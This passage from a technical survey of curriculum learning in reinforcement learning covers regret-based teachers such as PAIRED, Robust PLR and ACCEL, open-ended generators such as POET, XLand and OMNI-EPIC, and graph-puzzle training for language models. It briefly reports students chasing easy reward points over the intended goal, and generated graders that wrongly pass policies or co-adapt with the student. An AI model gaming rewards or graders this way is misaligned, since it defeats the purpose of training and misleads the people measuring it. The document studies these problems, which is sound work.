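Suppose there are three mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal:

| Maze | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
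|---|---|---|---|
| goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| hard but solvable | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The worst-case teacher picks the walled-in maze, where the student can learn nothing, while the regret teacher picks the hard maze. If the student's return in the hard maze rises to 0.95, regret there falls to 0.05 and the regret teacher switches to the easy maze. Domain randomization picks each maze a third of the time, before and after the improvement.

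High regret doesn't always mean that a level is good practice. An untrained student opens the 20-press lock about once in a million episodes, so its regret there is almost 1. When only one press remains, its regret is 0.5. A teacher that chose levels by their exact regret would therefore pick the full lock, from which the student learns almost nothing. Minimax regret describes a desirable final policy, but it doesn't provide a useful order of practice. In the first regret-based method, that order comes largely from how the method estimates regret.

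### A second student as a yardstick

Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return on each level, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, uses a second student's return in place of this best return. They call the main student the protagonist, the second student the antagonist, and the teacher the adversary. All three are neural networks trained with reinforcement learning.

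1. The teacher builds a level. In the maze experiments it places the student, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one at a time.
2. Both students play the level several times.
3. The method estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The teacher and the antagonist train to raise this estimate, and the protagonist trains to lower it.

If the antagonist solves the hard maze at least once and the protagonist averages 0.2, the teacher earns 0.8. If the goal is walled in, both students score 0 and the teacher earns 0. This gives the teacher an incentive to build levels that at least one student can solve.

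On the lock, the estimate ranks the levels very differently from true regret. Suppose both students still press at random and the antagonist gets four attempts. With one press to go, it succeeds at least once with probability 0.94, so the expected estimate is 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44. The estimate falls to 0.29 with three presses to go and 0.003 with ten. The teacher's reward is now highest on the easiest levels, because the antagonist also presses at random.

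Dennis and colleagues give another reason why the curriculum starts easy. Their maze reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit), so faster solutions earn more. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that needs 25 steps earns 0.91 and one that needs 100 earns 0.64. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the teacher earns more from the shorter one. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the teacher has to build longer ones.

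In one variant, the two students train on the ordinary task reward and only the teacher trains on regret. Students trained this way solved more complex mazes, probably because regret depends partly on the other student's luck, which makes it a noisy reward.

### When minimax regret ensures success

The main theorem concerns tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. It assumes that:

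- every success earns more than every failure;
- returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure;
- some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Every minimax regret policy then also succeeds wherever success is possible. To see why, let C be the gap between the worst success and the best failure. On every level, the policy in the third assumption ends up in the same class as the best policy for that level, so its regret is below C. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it can't have the smallest worst-case regret.

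The other two rules lack this property. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, policy A earns 0 on both of two levels, while policy B earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second, where success is impossible. Maximin selects A because its worst result is 0 and B's is −1. In another example with five levels, a steady policy earns 75 on each, which counts as success. Five rival policies each earn 100 on four levels but fail the other and earn 0 there. The rivals average 80, so domain randomization selects one of them. Minimax regret selects the steady policy because its largest regret is 25, while each rival's is 100. The steady policy averages 5 points less than the rivals but never fails, so it is the better choice only if avoiding a failure matters enough to justify the lower average.

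The second assumption is strict enough to exclude the maze reward above, which gives 0 for a failure and anything from 0.1 to almost 1 for a success. Successes can differ by almost 0.9, but the gap between the worst success and a failure is only 0.1, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments in the same paper. For example, suppose a thorough student solves every maze but searches one short maze so slowly that it earns 0.4 instead of a possible 0.95. A hasty student loses at most 0.3 on the mazes it solves, but fails a long one where the best return is 0.5. Their largest regrets are 0.55 and 0.5, so minimax regret selects the hasty student even though it fails a maze. A flat, undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the goal would satisfy the assumption, but it would also remove the teacher's extra reward for short mazes.

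A second theorem links PAIRED to minimax regret. It assumes a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. It also assumes that the teacher and the antagonist could not raise regret by changing together. Without this second condition, the players can reach a Nash equilibrium in which the protagonist has learned nothing. For example, suppose the teacher builds only walled-in mazes and both students stand still in every maze. Neither student can gain by moving, because the goal is out of reach, and the teacher can't gain by opening a path, because neither student would take it.

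Without coordination, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. A peer reviewer of the paper objected that there is little reason to expect the antagonist to outperform the protagonist. The researchers tried two remedies that always used the best current agent as the benchmark. Both did worse than the original method, perhaps because the teacher could no longer coordinate with a fixed partner.

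### From scattered blocks to a labyrinth

Dennis and colleagues trained students on small grids and tested them on levels that people had designed. The students saw only a five-by-five window of tiles. The table gives the share of successful attempts in the two hardest tests.

| Test level | PAIRED | Worst-case teacher | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

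Each figure comes from five training runs with ten attempts each. On simpler grids of scattered blocks, domain randomization did about as well as PAIRED. PAIRED's advantage appeared on levels with long, winding corridors, which random placement rarely produces. Still, its students failed most attempts at both levels, so they were far from solving every solvable maze.

The teacher is also a reinforcement learner, so it can run into the zero-reward problem too. In another design, the teacher went through the grid tile by tile and decided what to put on each. Students trained this way solved mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained teacher of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, so both students score 0 and the teacher gets no signal to improve.

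### Why train on fewer levels?

A teacher can also search for high-regret levels instead of building them. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) applied the same theory to prioritized level replay. If the replay scores measured regret, the replayed levels would come from a regret teacher. But the original method also trains the student on new random levels, and the student can improve its average on those while doing worse in its worst case.

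Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on this damage at equilibrium:

excess worst-case regret ≤ 2 × (highest return − lowest return) × share of training on fresh levels

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and fresh levels make up 5 per cent of training, the student's worst-case regret is within 0.1 of the minimum. If they make up half, the limit is 1, which is no guarantee at all because regret can't exceed 1. If the student never trains on fresh levels, the excess is zero. The researchers therefore changed the algorithm, and the new version is known as Robust PLR:

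1. The teacher decides at random whether to try a fresh level or replay a stored one.
2. On a fresh level, the student plays but doesn't learn. The teacher stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough.
3. On a stored level, the student plays and learns, and the teacher updates the score.

Robust PLR has no antagonist, so it needs another estimate of regret. Jiang and colleagues used two. Positive value loss is the earlier replay score with negative errors set to zero:

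positive value loss = (1/T) × Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} × δ_k, 0)

Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the student's predictions with R_max, the highest return it has ever had on that level:

MaxMC = (1/T) × Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

*TRACED* (2025) defines R_max as an undiscounted return. In the three-step episode from the previous section, the student predicted returns of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. If the episode ends with a reward of 1, positive value loss is 0.4, the same as the earlier score. If it ends with 0, all the errors are negative, so positive value loss is 0, whereas the earlier score would be 0.6. MaxMC is 0.4 in both cases if the student has solved the level before. On a level the student has never solved, both estimates settle near zero, whether the level is impossible or just too hard. The proof assumes true regret, so it doesn't directly cover training with either estimate.

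In the maze tests, both the original PLR and Robust PLR did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED after 3 billion. Robust PLR also beat the original when both made the same number of updates. In a car-racing game, Robust PLR used half its episodes only to score tracks, so its student learned from half as much data as the original's. Its student still drove better on 20 copies of Formula 1 tracks. These results fit the theory, but they don't show that training reached an equilibrium. Leaving out random tracks also concentrates practice on difficult ones, which could help even without an equilibrium.

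PAIRED did badly in car racing. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues) reports that its teacher found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist's driving. The tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist eventually drove poorly even on easy ones. Storing and replaying the teacher's tracks prevented much of the damage, but the student still did worse than with domain randomization.

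### Small edits to useful levels

Random search works less well as levels get larger, because useful levels become rarer. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which extends Robust PLR by editing levels that have already proved useful. After the student trains on a stored level, the teacher makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a block. The student plays the edited level without learning, and the teacher keeps the level if its positive value loss is high. Mazes start as empty rooms and fill up through repeated edits.

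ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. This is plausible for many mazes, but adding a single block can make the goal unreachable. The regret check removes such levels. Because the student trains only on levels with high estimated regret, ACCEL has the same guarantee as Robust PLR at equilibrium.

The researchers trained students on small mazes and tested them on mazes of 51 by 51 tiles. ACCEL's students solved 53 per cent of the large mazes and Robust PLR's solved 25 per cent, while the other methods failed. The researchers also trained two-legged walkers on rough terrain, with ten runs per method. The table shows the share of test courses that the walkers completed.

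| Test terrain | Robust PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| stairs (absent from training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| mixed obstacles | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| extremely hard mixture | 1% | 2% | 12% |

ALP-GMM, the learning-progress teacher described earlier, came close to ACCEL only on pits. To find out why ACCEL did better, Parker-Holder and colleagues added editing to Robust PLR but still started from random levels. Editing improved the results, but starting on easy terrain helped the walkers more. Part of ACCEL's lead therefore comes from its easy starting terrain, which the designer has to know how to specify.

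### Does training reach an equilibrium?

All these guarantees describe an equilibrium, where neither the student nor the teacher can gain by changing strategy alone. In the earlier example of two doors that look alike, the student earns 1 for going left on level A and 3 for going right on level B. The student and a regret teacher can keep adapting to each other forever without reaching an equilibrium, but one exists. In it, the student goes right three quarters of the time, so its regret is 0.75 on both levels. The teacher serves A three quarters of the time, so the student earns the same on average from either door.

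Even at this equilibrium, the policy could earn a poor average, because the guarantee only limits the largest regret on any one level. In the real world, A makes up 90 per cent of cases, so the minimax regret policy earns an average of 0.45, while always going left earns 0.9.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) argues that PAIRED is unlikely to reach an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues' analysis assumes that players choose from a finite set of policies, but in practice each player adjusts a neural network by small steps. The loss then has many local optima for both players, and no known theorem ensures that such training converges.

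Monette and colleagues simplify the teacher. It has a fixed list of levels and adjusts only the probability of each. Its reward is the average regret plus a bonus for spreading its choices, and it learns much faster than the student. For a given student, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(regret/α), where α sets the size of the bonus. In the three-maze example, the teacher would choose the hard maze about 95 per cent of the time with α = 0.2 and about 51 per cent of the time with α = 1. The bonus gives the teacher a single best response to each student, but it means the student no longer minimizes exactly its largest regret.

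With this change, the researchers proved the field's first convergence guarantee. At some point during training, the student reaches a policy where the gradient of its objective is close to zero, but the proof doesn't show that this is the final policy. The proof assumes a finite set of levels, bounded rewards and a policy that keeps some randomness.

The theorem also doesn't show that the policy is good in absolute terms. If the list contained only the full 20-press lock, an untrained student would already meet a tolerance of 0.001, because its gradient is below 0.00001. The theorem rules out endless cycling, but it doesn't solve the original problem of rare rewards.

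The practical version of the method also departs from the theory by using PPO and, in most environments, replacing low-scoring levels with new ones. In small mazes, where the researchers could calculate regret exactly, the regret version did far better than other methods on the hardest solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, a more varied set of grid tasks, the method brought a considerable gain only when the teacher scored levels by learnability. The convergence proof doesn't cover that score, because raising learnability isn't the exact opposite of the student's goal.

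### When regret can't fall any further

Training can also reach an equilibrium too early. In the earlier example of the two T-shaped mazes, all the training goes to those mazes even though the student can only guess in them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who study minimax regret as a defence against goal misgeneralization, give a formula that separates the two parts of regret on a mix of levels:

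average regret = (best average return of any single policy − student's average return) + irreducible regret

For a student that guesses in the T-mazes, the first part is 0 and the second is 1. Only the first part measures what the student can still learn, but the teacher responds to the sum.

Beukman and colleagues use a game with 64 levers to show that a minimax regret policy can perform poorly. The correct lever gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −1. The student can see which lever is correct on some levels but not on others, where the rewards are ten times as large. Guessing on a hidden level has an expected return of about −9.7, and the best possible return is 10, so the regret is about 19.7. Regret on a visible level can't exceed 2, so a student could pull the wrong lever on every visible level and still have a minimax regret policy. Robust PLR with exact regret trained its student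 almost entirely on hidden levels, and the student failed on the visible ones.

Their remedy, ReMiDi, solves a series of games:

1. Train with a regret teacher until regret stops falling.
2. Keep the student's behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise on the levels used so far.
3. Start a new regret teacher on the levels that the student can tell apart from those, and train only in the new situations.
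4. Repeat with the remaining levels.

If each game reaches its equilibrium, regret on the earlier levels stays the same, and the largest regret on the remaining levels does not increase. In the lever game, ReMiDi's student always chose correctly when the answer was visible. In four simulated robot tasks, some levels required a hidden arbitrary action and others required walking. Robust PLR's average walking scores ranged from −50 to 126, and ReMiDi's from 193 to 344.

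These experiments used exact regret and levels designed to cause stagnation. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are imperfect. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise on earlier levels, and its practical version uses a single network, which may lose earlier behaviour that it should retain.

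### Designing more than the level

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MAESTRO, a later method in which the teacher picks an environment and the other players in it together, because an opponent may be hard to beat on one map and easy on another. It also proves that the student still has a minimax regret policy at equilibrium.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, return to teachers that build levels. In their mazes, a locked door matters only if it blocks every route to the goal, and random placement seldom produces such a door. PAIRED's teacher has difficulty learning to build these levels because it gets a single reward after the whole maze is complete, which doesn't show which parts mattered. Mead and colleagues' teacher instead builds each part of the maze just before the student sees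 it, and gets a reward for that part based on what the student does next. Combined with a new estimate of regret, this method matched or beat replay methods in small mazes and did much better than them in large ones. Because the new estimate can overrate impossible levels, the teacher scores any level the student has never solved as zero.

When a teacher designs tasks as well as levels, most combinations may be impossible. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, a student receives an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square" in a grid of up to six rooms. A small program tracks the student's progress and gives a reward of 1 at the end. When the researchers sampled instructions and grids independently, only 2.7 per cent of the pairs were solvable. In this setting, students trained with domain randomization solved almost nothing. Versions of Robust PLR and ACCEL did far better, and the share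 of their stored pairs that were solvable rose towards 100 per cent.

The ACCEL version edited both instructions and grids, and it did worse when either kind of edit was disabled. Making one change at a time instead of the usual seven to ten reduced performance by about 40 per cent, while making 20 changes had little effect.

The researchers then restricted instructions to objects present in the grid, which made 83.4 per cent of the pairs solvable. Domain randomization now matched the regret-based methods, at about 92 per cent on 150 hand-designed test problems. The regret-based methods gained only 1 to 3 points from the change, so their advantage in the first experiment came mostly from avoiding impossible problems. A designer who can rule those out in advance may not need a regret teacher.

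## How can a program keep inventing new environments?

Most of the teachers described so far choose levels from a space that a designer laid out, such as small grids with up to 50 blocks. Once a student has mastered that space, the teacher has no new challenges to give it. Researchers in a field called open-endedness try to build programs that keep producing new challenges and solving them. They take inspiration from biological evolution, which produced both tall trees and the giraffes that eat their leaves.

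### POET

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built a program that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. The walker senses the ground ahead and controls its hips and knees. It earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the episode. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

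POET starts with flat ground and one untrained student. It then repeats these steps, some of them only at set intervals:

1. It copies courses whose students score at least 200 and randomly changes their obstacle settings. For example, the widest gap may grow from 0.8 to 1.2 units.
2. It tries the parent course's student on each of the 512 copies and discards those where the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
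3. From the rest, it admits the courses that differ most from those it already has. Each new course gets its own student, copied from the parent's. When there are more than 20 active courses, the oldest drop out.
4. It trains each student on its own course. The learning algorithm, called evolution strategies, tests 512 slightly altered copies of the student's network and shifts the network towards those that score best.
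5. It tries every student on every other course, both as it is and after one training step. If a visitor beats the resident student, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

The score limits exclude courses that are too easy or too hard, much like Florensa and colleagues' rule of 10 to 90 per cent success. The preference for novelty spreads the courses over different kinds of terrain. Each student practises on only one course, so it can't forget an old course while learning a new one. But this produces a collection of specialists, whereas prioritized level replay and PAIRED aim to train one student that can handle every level.

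### Could a simpler method solve the same courses?

Wang and colleagues used POET's learning algorithm to train new students from scratch on each of five hard courses that POET had created and solved. The best scores on the five courses ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed to solve a course.

These students earned points for every step forward, but they stopped at the first serious obstacle because that kept their points and avoided the penalty for falling. To do better, they would have had to learn to jump, and early attempts at jumping mostly end in falls. A reward for progress can therefore leave a student stuck even when it isn't cheating.

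The researchers also tried a conventional curriculum that led straight from flat ground to the target course. At each stage, every obstacle setting either stayed the same or moved one step towards its target value, and the student advanced when it scored 200. This often worked for courses with one extreme feature, such as very wide gaps, but fell well short on courses that combined two or three extremes of stump height, gap width and roughness.

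Both comparisons favour POET, because the targets were courses that it had already solved. POET can't be aimed at a course chosen in advance, so it might never solve the one a designer has in mind. The straight curriculum also got only as much training as POET had used on the target and its ancestors, not counting POET's training on other branches. A full run took about 10 days on 256 processor cores.

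### Why detours help

In one run, the student on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET then created a similar course with small stumps and placed a copy of this student on it. The copy kept stumbling, but after several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and step over the stumps. POET then tested the copy on the original flat course, where it outscored the crouching student and replaced it. After further training there, the upright walker scored 349. When the researchers trained the crouching student for 3,000 more iterations without transfers, it reached only 309 and never stood up.

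The best way to walk on flat ground therefore came from a harder course. A curriculum that only moves from easy to hard would not have produced it, because students never return to an easier level to replace what they learned there.

About half of POET's attempts to transfer a better student to a course succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off, POET solved no courses that were extreme in all three respects.

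### Enhanced POET

The original POET measured novelty by comparing obstacle settings, such as stump heights. That works only for terrain that a few numbers can describe, and such terrain eventually runs out of variety. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. Mutations can add parts to the network, so the terrain can become arbitrarily complex.

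To compare such courses, the new version looks at how they rank the students. It tests all current and past students on each course, treats very low scores as equal and very high scores as equal, and converts the rest to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose there are three students:

| Course | Shuffler | Strider | High-stepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| slightly bumpy | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
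| high stumps | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The students rank the same on the flat and bumpy courses, so the distance between those courses is zero, however different they look. The distance between the flat course and the stumps is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.22. A course counts as novel if it rewards different abilities. On the original terrain, this measure needed 82 per cent more computation than the hand-made measure to produce equally varied and difficult courses, but it requires no knowledge of what the courses contain.

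The researchers also made transfers stricter. An agent from another environment now replaces the current agent only if it beats the best of that agent's last five scores, both before and after a training step. This cut the computation needed by about a fifth.

Wang and colleagues measured whether the program was still inventing by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for every student so far and that POET later solved. The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations with the original version, but was still rising with Enhanced POET when the runs ended at 60,000. Its growth slowed after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to solve. They expect that even Enhanced POET would eventually run out of new courses, because a walker can physically cross only so many.

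The researchers repeated the earlier controls with two learning algorithms, evolution strategies and PPO, again choosing target courses that POET had solved. Both algorithms could solve courses from early in a run, but neither solved any of the late ones, whether trained on them directly or on terrain that rose gradually from flat ground to its full height.

### Billions of tasks for one student

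In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at the AI company DeepMind trained each student to handle a huge range of tasks. Their environment, XLand, combines three-dimensional worlds, other players and goals built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The student earns 1 point for each time step in which its goal is met and nothing otherwise.

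A random XLand task is usually too easy or too hard. Before using a task, the teacher therefore runs ten episodes with the student and ten with a policy that acts at random. It accepts the task if:

- the student rarely gets a high score;
- the student usually does better than random play;
- random play gets a low score.

For example, the teacher might require the student to beat random play by more than 2 points in all ten episodes without ever exceeding 450 out of 900. The thresholds change during training as the better students' settings are copied to others in the population. Without this filter, the students' score at the 10th percentile of test tasks, which reflects performance on the tasks they do worst on, fell by about 65 per cent.

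Besides using the filter, the researchers replaced the task reward for the first two generations of students with a reward for any change in whether the goal was met. A student could earn it by picking up a sphere, then earn it again by putting the sphere down. This encouraged exploration, and the students scored at least one point on 91 per cent of test tasks. But their normalized score at the 10th percentile was only 23 per cent, because the reward did not train them to keep the goal satisfied. Later generations trained on the task reward and raised the two figures to 95 and 82 per cent. XLand is therefore evidence for combining a curriculum with an exploration reward, not for a curriculum alone.

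*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes a successor called AdA that the team trained without shaping rewards. The new version of XLand has more than 10^40 possible tasks, and the team sampled a pool of 25 billion. This version adds rules such as "when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears". Some rules are hidden, so the student has to experiment. It gets several attempts at each task and remembers its earlier attempts.

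The team compared uniform sampling with two curricula, a filter like the earlier one and a version of Robust PLR. Both did much better than uniform sampling, and Robust PLR did best, especially when the student had many attempts. Each result comes from a single training run, although the team reports little variation between runs. Under both curricula, the selected tasks became more complex as training went on, even though no rule favoured complexity. Students also did better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with one of 200 million.

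AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did on 30 hand-designed tasks. But it failed a task in which the player must use one object to move another, a situation that almost never occurs in XLand. A teacher can select only from what the generator produces, which is a reason to give the generator a richer language than a list of relations and rules.

### Which tasks are worth inventing?

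A richer language also allows endless trivial variations. A student in a kitchen could spend its whole training arranging cutlery in slightly different patterns, improving a little on each. A teacher that selects tasks by learning progress would keep assigning these, because the student is still learning.

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that formulas for novelty or interest are proxies that a program can game by producing many trivial results that differ only superficially. They instead use a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, given what the student can already do. They reason that the model was trained on a great deal of human writing about what is interesting and what is boring.

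They tested this in Crafter, the simplified version of Minecraft. The task list contained 15 that the researchers considered interesting, 90 repetitive ones such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 that always ended in failure. The teacher first weighted tasks by learning progress, then multiplied the weight by 0.001 for every task that the language model GPT-3 classified as boring. A task counted as learned if the student succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time.

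| Teacher | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| uniform sampling | 4 | 3 |
| learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

Students learned more tasks overall with the filter, even though it discouraged most of the tasks. Collecting one piece of wood takes much the same skill as collecting seven, so a student could learn many repetitive tasks while practising others.

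The language model judges whether a task's description is interesting, which is still only a proxy for whether the task will help the student later. The two were easy to reconcile in this experiment because the researchers had defined "boring" as repetitive. The filter worked almost as well as one that used their own labels, which shows that GPT-3 could recognize repetition. It also handled synonyms such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". Neither test shows that it can recognize a task that seems boring but will help the student later.

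Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance which intermediate steps lead to a distant achievement. They give the example of microwave ovens, which came from research on radar. If they are right, a filter that rejects tasks because they seem uninteresting will sometimes reject steps that matter, and POET's results make this a serious concern. The filter used in Crafter didn't remove boring tasks entirely, but reduced each one's weight to a thousandth of its original value.

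### Environments written as code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the whole environment. The model first reads descriptions of related tasks that earlier students solved or failed, then proposes a new one. It writes a Python program that builds the world in a physics simulator, calculates the reward, determines when the episode ends and checks for success. If the program doesn't compile, the model can try up to five times to fix it. A language model then compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interesting enough.

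A simulated robot trains on each accepted task, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task. If the robot fails, the model can simplify the world or change the reward function and try again. In one run, after a robot learned to cross a bridge with moving segments, the model proposed a bridge that also had gaps, and the robot learned to cross that too. After a robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing anything. Robots trained on 22 tasks in that run and solved 16.

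When the researchers removed either the record of earlier tasks or the preference for interesting ones, the program produced less varied tasks. It also did worse on a version of Enhanced POET's count that includes only interesting tasks. But a language model decided which tasks were interesting enough to count, so this comparison partly checks one language-model judgement against another. The measure of variety is more independent, although the researchers calculated it from runs in which they assumed that robots would solve every task.

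Python can in principle describe any environment a computer can simulate, but the model in these experiments could use only one physics simulator. Each robot was again a specialist. Eurekaverse (2024) uses a language model more narrowly, to write code for terrain on which robots practise physical skills. Genie (2024) instead trains a neural network to generate playable game environments. Code that runs in an existing simulator is more limited, but the simulator guarantees consistent physics.

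### One level from prompt to training

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (February 2026) uses generated code to prepare one student for a fixed target, the game Craftax. Craftax is a longer and harder version of Crafter in which players gather materials, make tools and armour, and descend through dungeon floors. The researchers wrote the first four levels, which were simple, and the language model Qwen3-235B wrote the rest.

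One of its early levels, number 112, let the student practise making iron armour without first completing all the usual preparations. The student started with useful items, and the workstations were already in place. Its descendant, level 143, came about as follows:

1. The teacher selected level 112 as a parent. To qualify, a level needs a success rate of at least 50 per cent, and the student must be failing more than three quarters of the time on any levels already derived from it. Among qualifying levels, the teacher favours those with high learnability.
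2. The language model received a description of level 112, the student's success rates there and in Craftax itself, and the rules of the game. The prompt asked for a level that trains a skill useful in the full game and adds only a small new difficulty.
3. The model described a level without the ready-made workstations and extra resources, and with more to achieve.
4. In a separate request, it turned the description into a Python program. Such a program can place objects and monsters, set the student's starting equipment, and change rules such as how fast the student gets hungry. It also lists the achievements that complete the level.
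5. The student played the level briefly to check that the program ran.
6. The level joined the training mix. When new levels arrive, they get 53 per cent of the simulated practice, older levels get 27 per cent and Craftax itself gets 20 per cent. The student's results then inform the next round of prompts.

The method also changes the reward. Students tended to ignore a level's goal and collect the easy points that Craftax gives for things like eating. The researchers therefore added a bonus for completing the goal, of at least twice the student's current average return in Craftax. The student never receives this bonus in Craftax itself, so it can't change which policy is best there, but it does mean the method isn't a pure curriculum.

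After 2 billion steps, the student's average return in unseen Craftax worlds was 48.6. The best alternative, training the same student on ordinary Craftax with no curriculum, reached 41.6. Prioritized level replay and two other methods that choose among random seeds did no better. A seed changes the map but not the rules or the starting equipment, so every seed requires the same long chain of preparations.

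The difference was largest late in the game. Students with generated levels made iron armour in 47 per cent of episodes, compared with 15 per cent for the best alternative. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15 per cent of episodes, which no other method's students ever did.

The researchers also removed parts of the method in turn:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| full method | 48.6 |
| parent levels chosen at random | 46.4 |
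| language model with 80 billion parameters | 45.9 |
| language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.4 |
| new goals and bonus, but unchanged worlds | 42.8 |
| no information about the student or parent level | 41.1 |
| no curriculum | 41.6 |

Adding the bonus without changing the worlds raised the return by only about 1 point, so the bonus explains little of the gain. Generating levels without information about the student didn't help.

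In the comparison, every method trained for the same number of game steps, but not for the same computing time. On the same hardware, a run with generated levels took about 32 hours and a run without a curriculum took 9, not counting the four additional processors that ran the language model. With equal time, the student without a curriculum could have practised for about three and a half times as many steps.

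### When the generator also writes the grader

POET's mutations don't change the scoring, and the goals in XLand and Craftax combine relations or achievements that the simulator checks. These generators can produce a useless or impossible level, but they can't easily make a failure count as a success.

The kitchen experiments by Zhang and colleagues give the language model more freedom by letting GPT-4 propose a task and list the states that the simulator should check. For the task "slice the potato with the knife", GPT-4 required the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, and finally the potato to be sliced. The check doesn't require the student to pick up the knife, so the states together don't express the task, even though the simulator reports each one correctly.

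In *OMNI-EPIC*, the language model writes both the reward function and the success check from scratch. For the task "run forward", the reward might encourage speed and natural joint movements, while the check tests only whether the robot has passed a certain point. The generated reward can therefore include the shaping terms that a curriculum was meant to replace. Faldor and colleagues argue that the check is harder to game because the robot doesn't train on it.

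But the check still affects later training. If it wrongly passes a policy, the program stores that faulty policy as a starting point for similar tasks. The language model may also respond to a false failure by simplifying a task the robot has already mastered, or by avoiding that skill in future proposals.

Such errors were common. When 50 people judged whether robots had completed their tasks, their verdicts matched the generated checks 72.7 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreements may be human mistakes, and the figure doesn't separate false successes from false failures. The researchers had considered models that judge images of the robot instead, but found them even less suitable at the time.

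Programs that don't run are more common but less harmful, because the teacher can detect them. About 40 per cent of the programs written for Craftax failed to compile or crashed in the brief trial. The researchers requested 12 levels for every 10 they needed and filled the remaining places with old ones, because repairing faulty code wasn't worth it. The trial doesn't show whether a level that runs can be completed.

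Impossible tasks also occur without language models. The final XLand students never scored on about 5 per cent of the test tasks, and Stooke and colleagues found that no human could have solved them either. Some required the student to make an opponent pick up an object. In one, a physics error had put the object out of reach. A filter based on the student's results removes such tasks from training, along with those that are still too hard for the student.

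By 2026, developers were also generating tasks and software environments for language models that use tools. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that build working environments or propose tasks from live software interfaces. It warns that when the student, the task generator and the grader all change together, they can adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stagnates or falls. It recommends separately measuring the student's ability, the grader's accuracy and the quality of the tasks.

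## Do curricula find rewards that auxiliary rewards miss?

Only a few studies have tried both easier levels and added rewards on the same task, and the results of the two most direct comparisons seem to conflict on which one works. The main reason is that only some added rewards can be earned before the student's first success.

### A graph puzzle that a small model never solves

Prakash and Buvanesh trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on graph puzzles. In each puzzle, several branches lead out from a central node, and the prompt lists which numbered nodes connect. The model has to write down the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. The target puzzles had ten branches with ten nodes each, and the model never solved one. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it correctly would succeed one time in ten, so this model probably couldn't follow a branch reliably.

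Prakash and Buvanesh started with a variant of GRPO that pays only for correct answers, then tried three methods designed for rare rewards:

- VinePPO judges each step of a solution by having the student finish the puzzle several times from just before the step and several times from just after it.
- Progress rewards use the same comparison, but a second model, called the prover, finishes the puzzle. The result is added to the usual training signal.
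- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning trains the student to get at least one of N attempts right, which encourages varied answers.

None of the four methods solved any target puzzles, although VinePPO and progress rewards trained for about five times as long as the others. All four learned to solve small puzzles with three branches of three nodes, which the untrained model already solved about 20 per cent of the time. The failures are therefore unlikely to come from faulty implementations.

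The researchers then went back to the plain algorithm and mixed easier puzzles into the training set in equal proportions.

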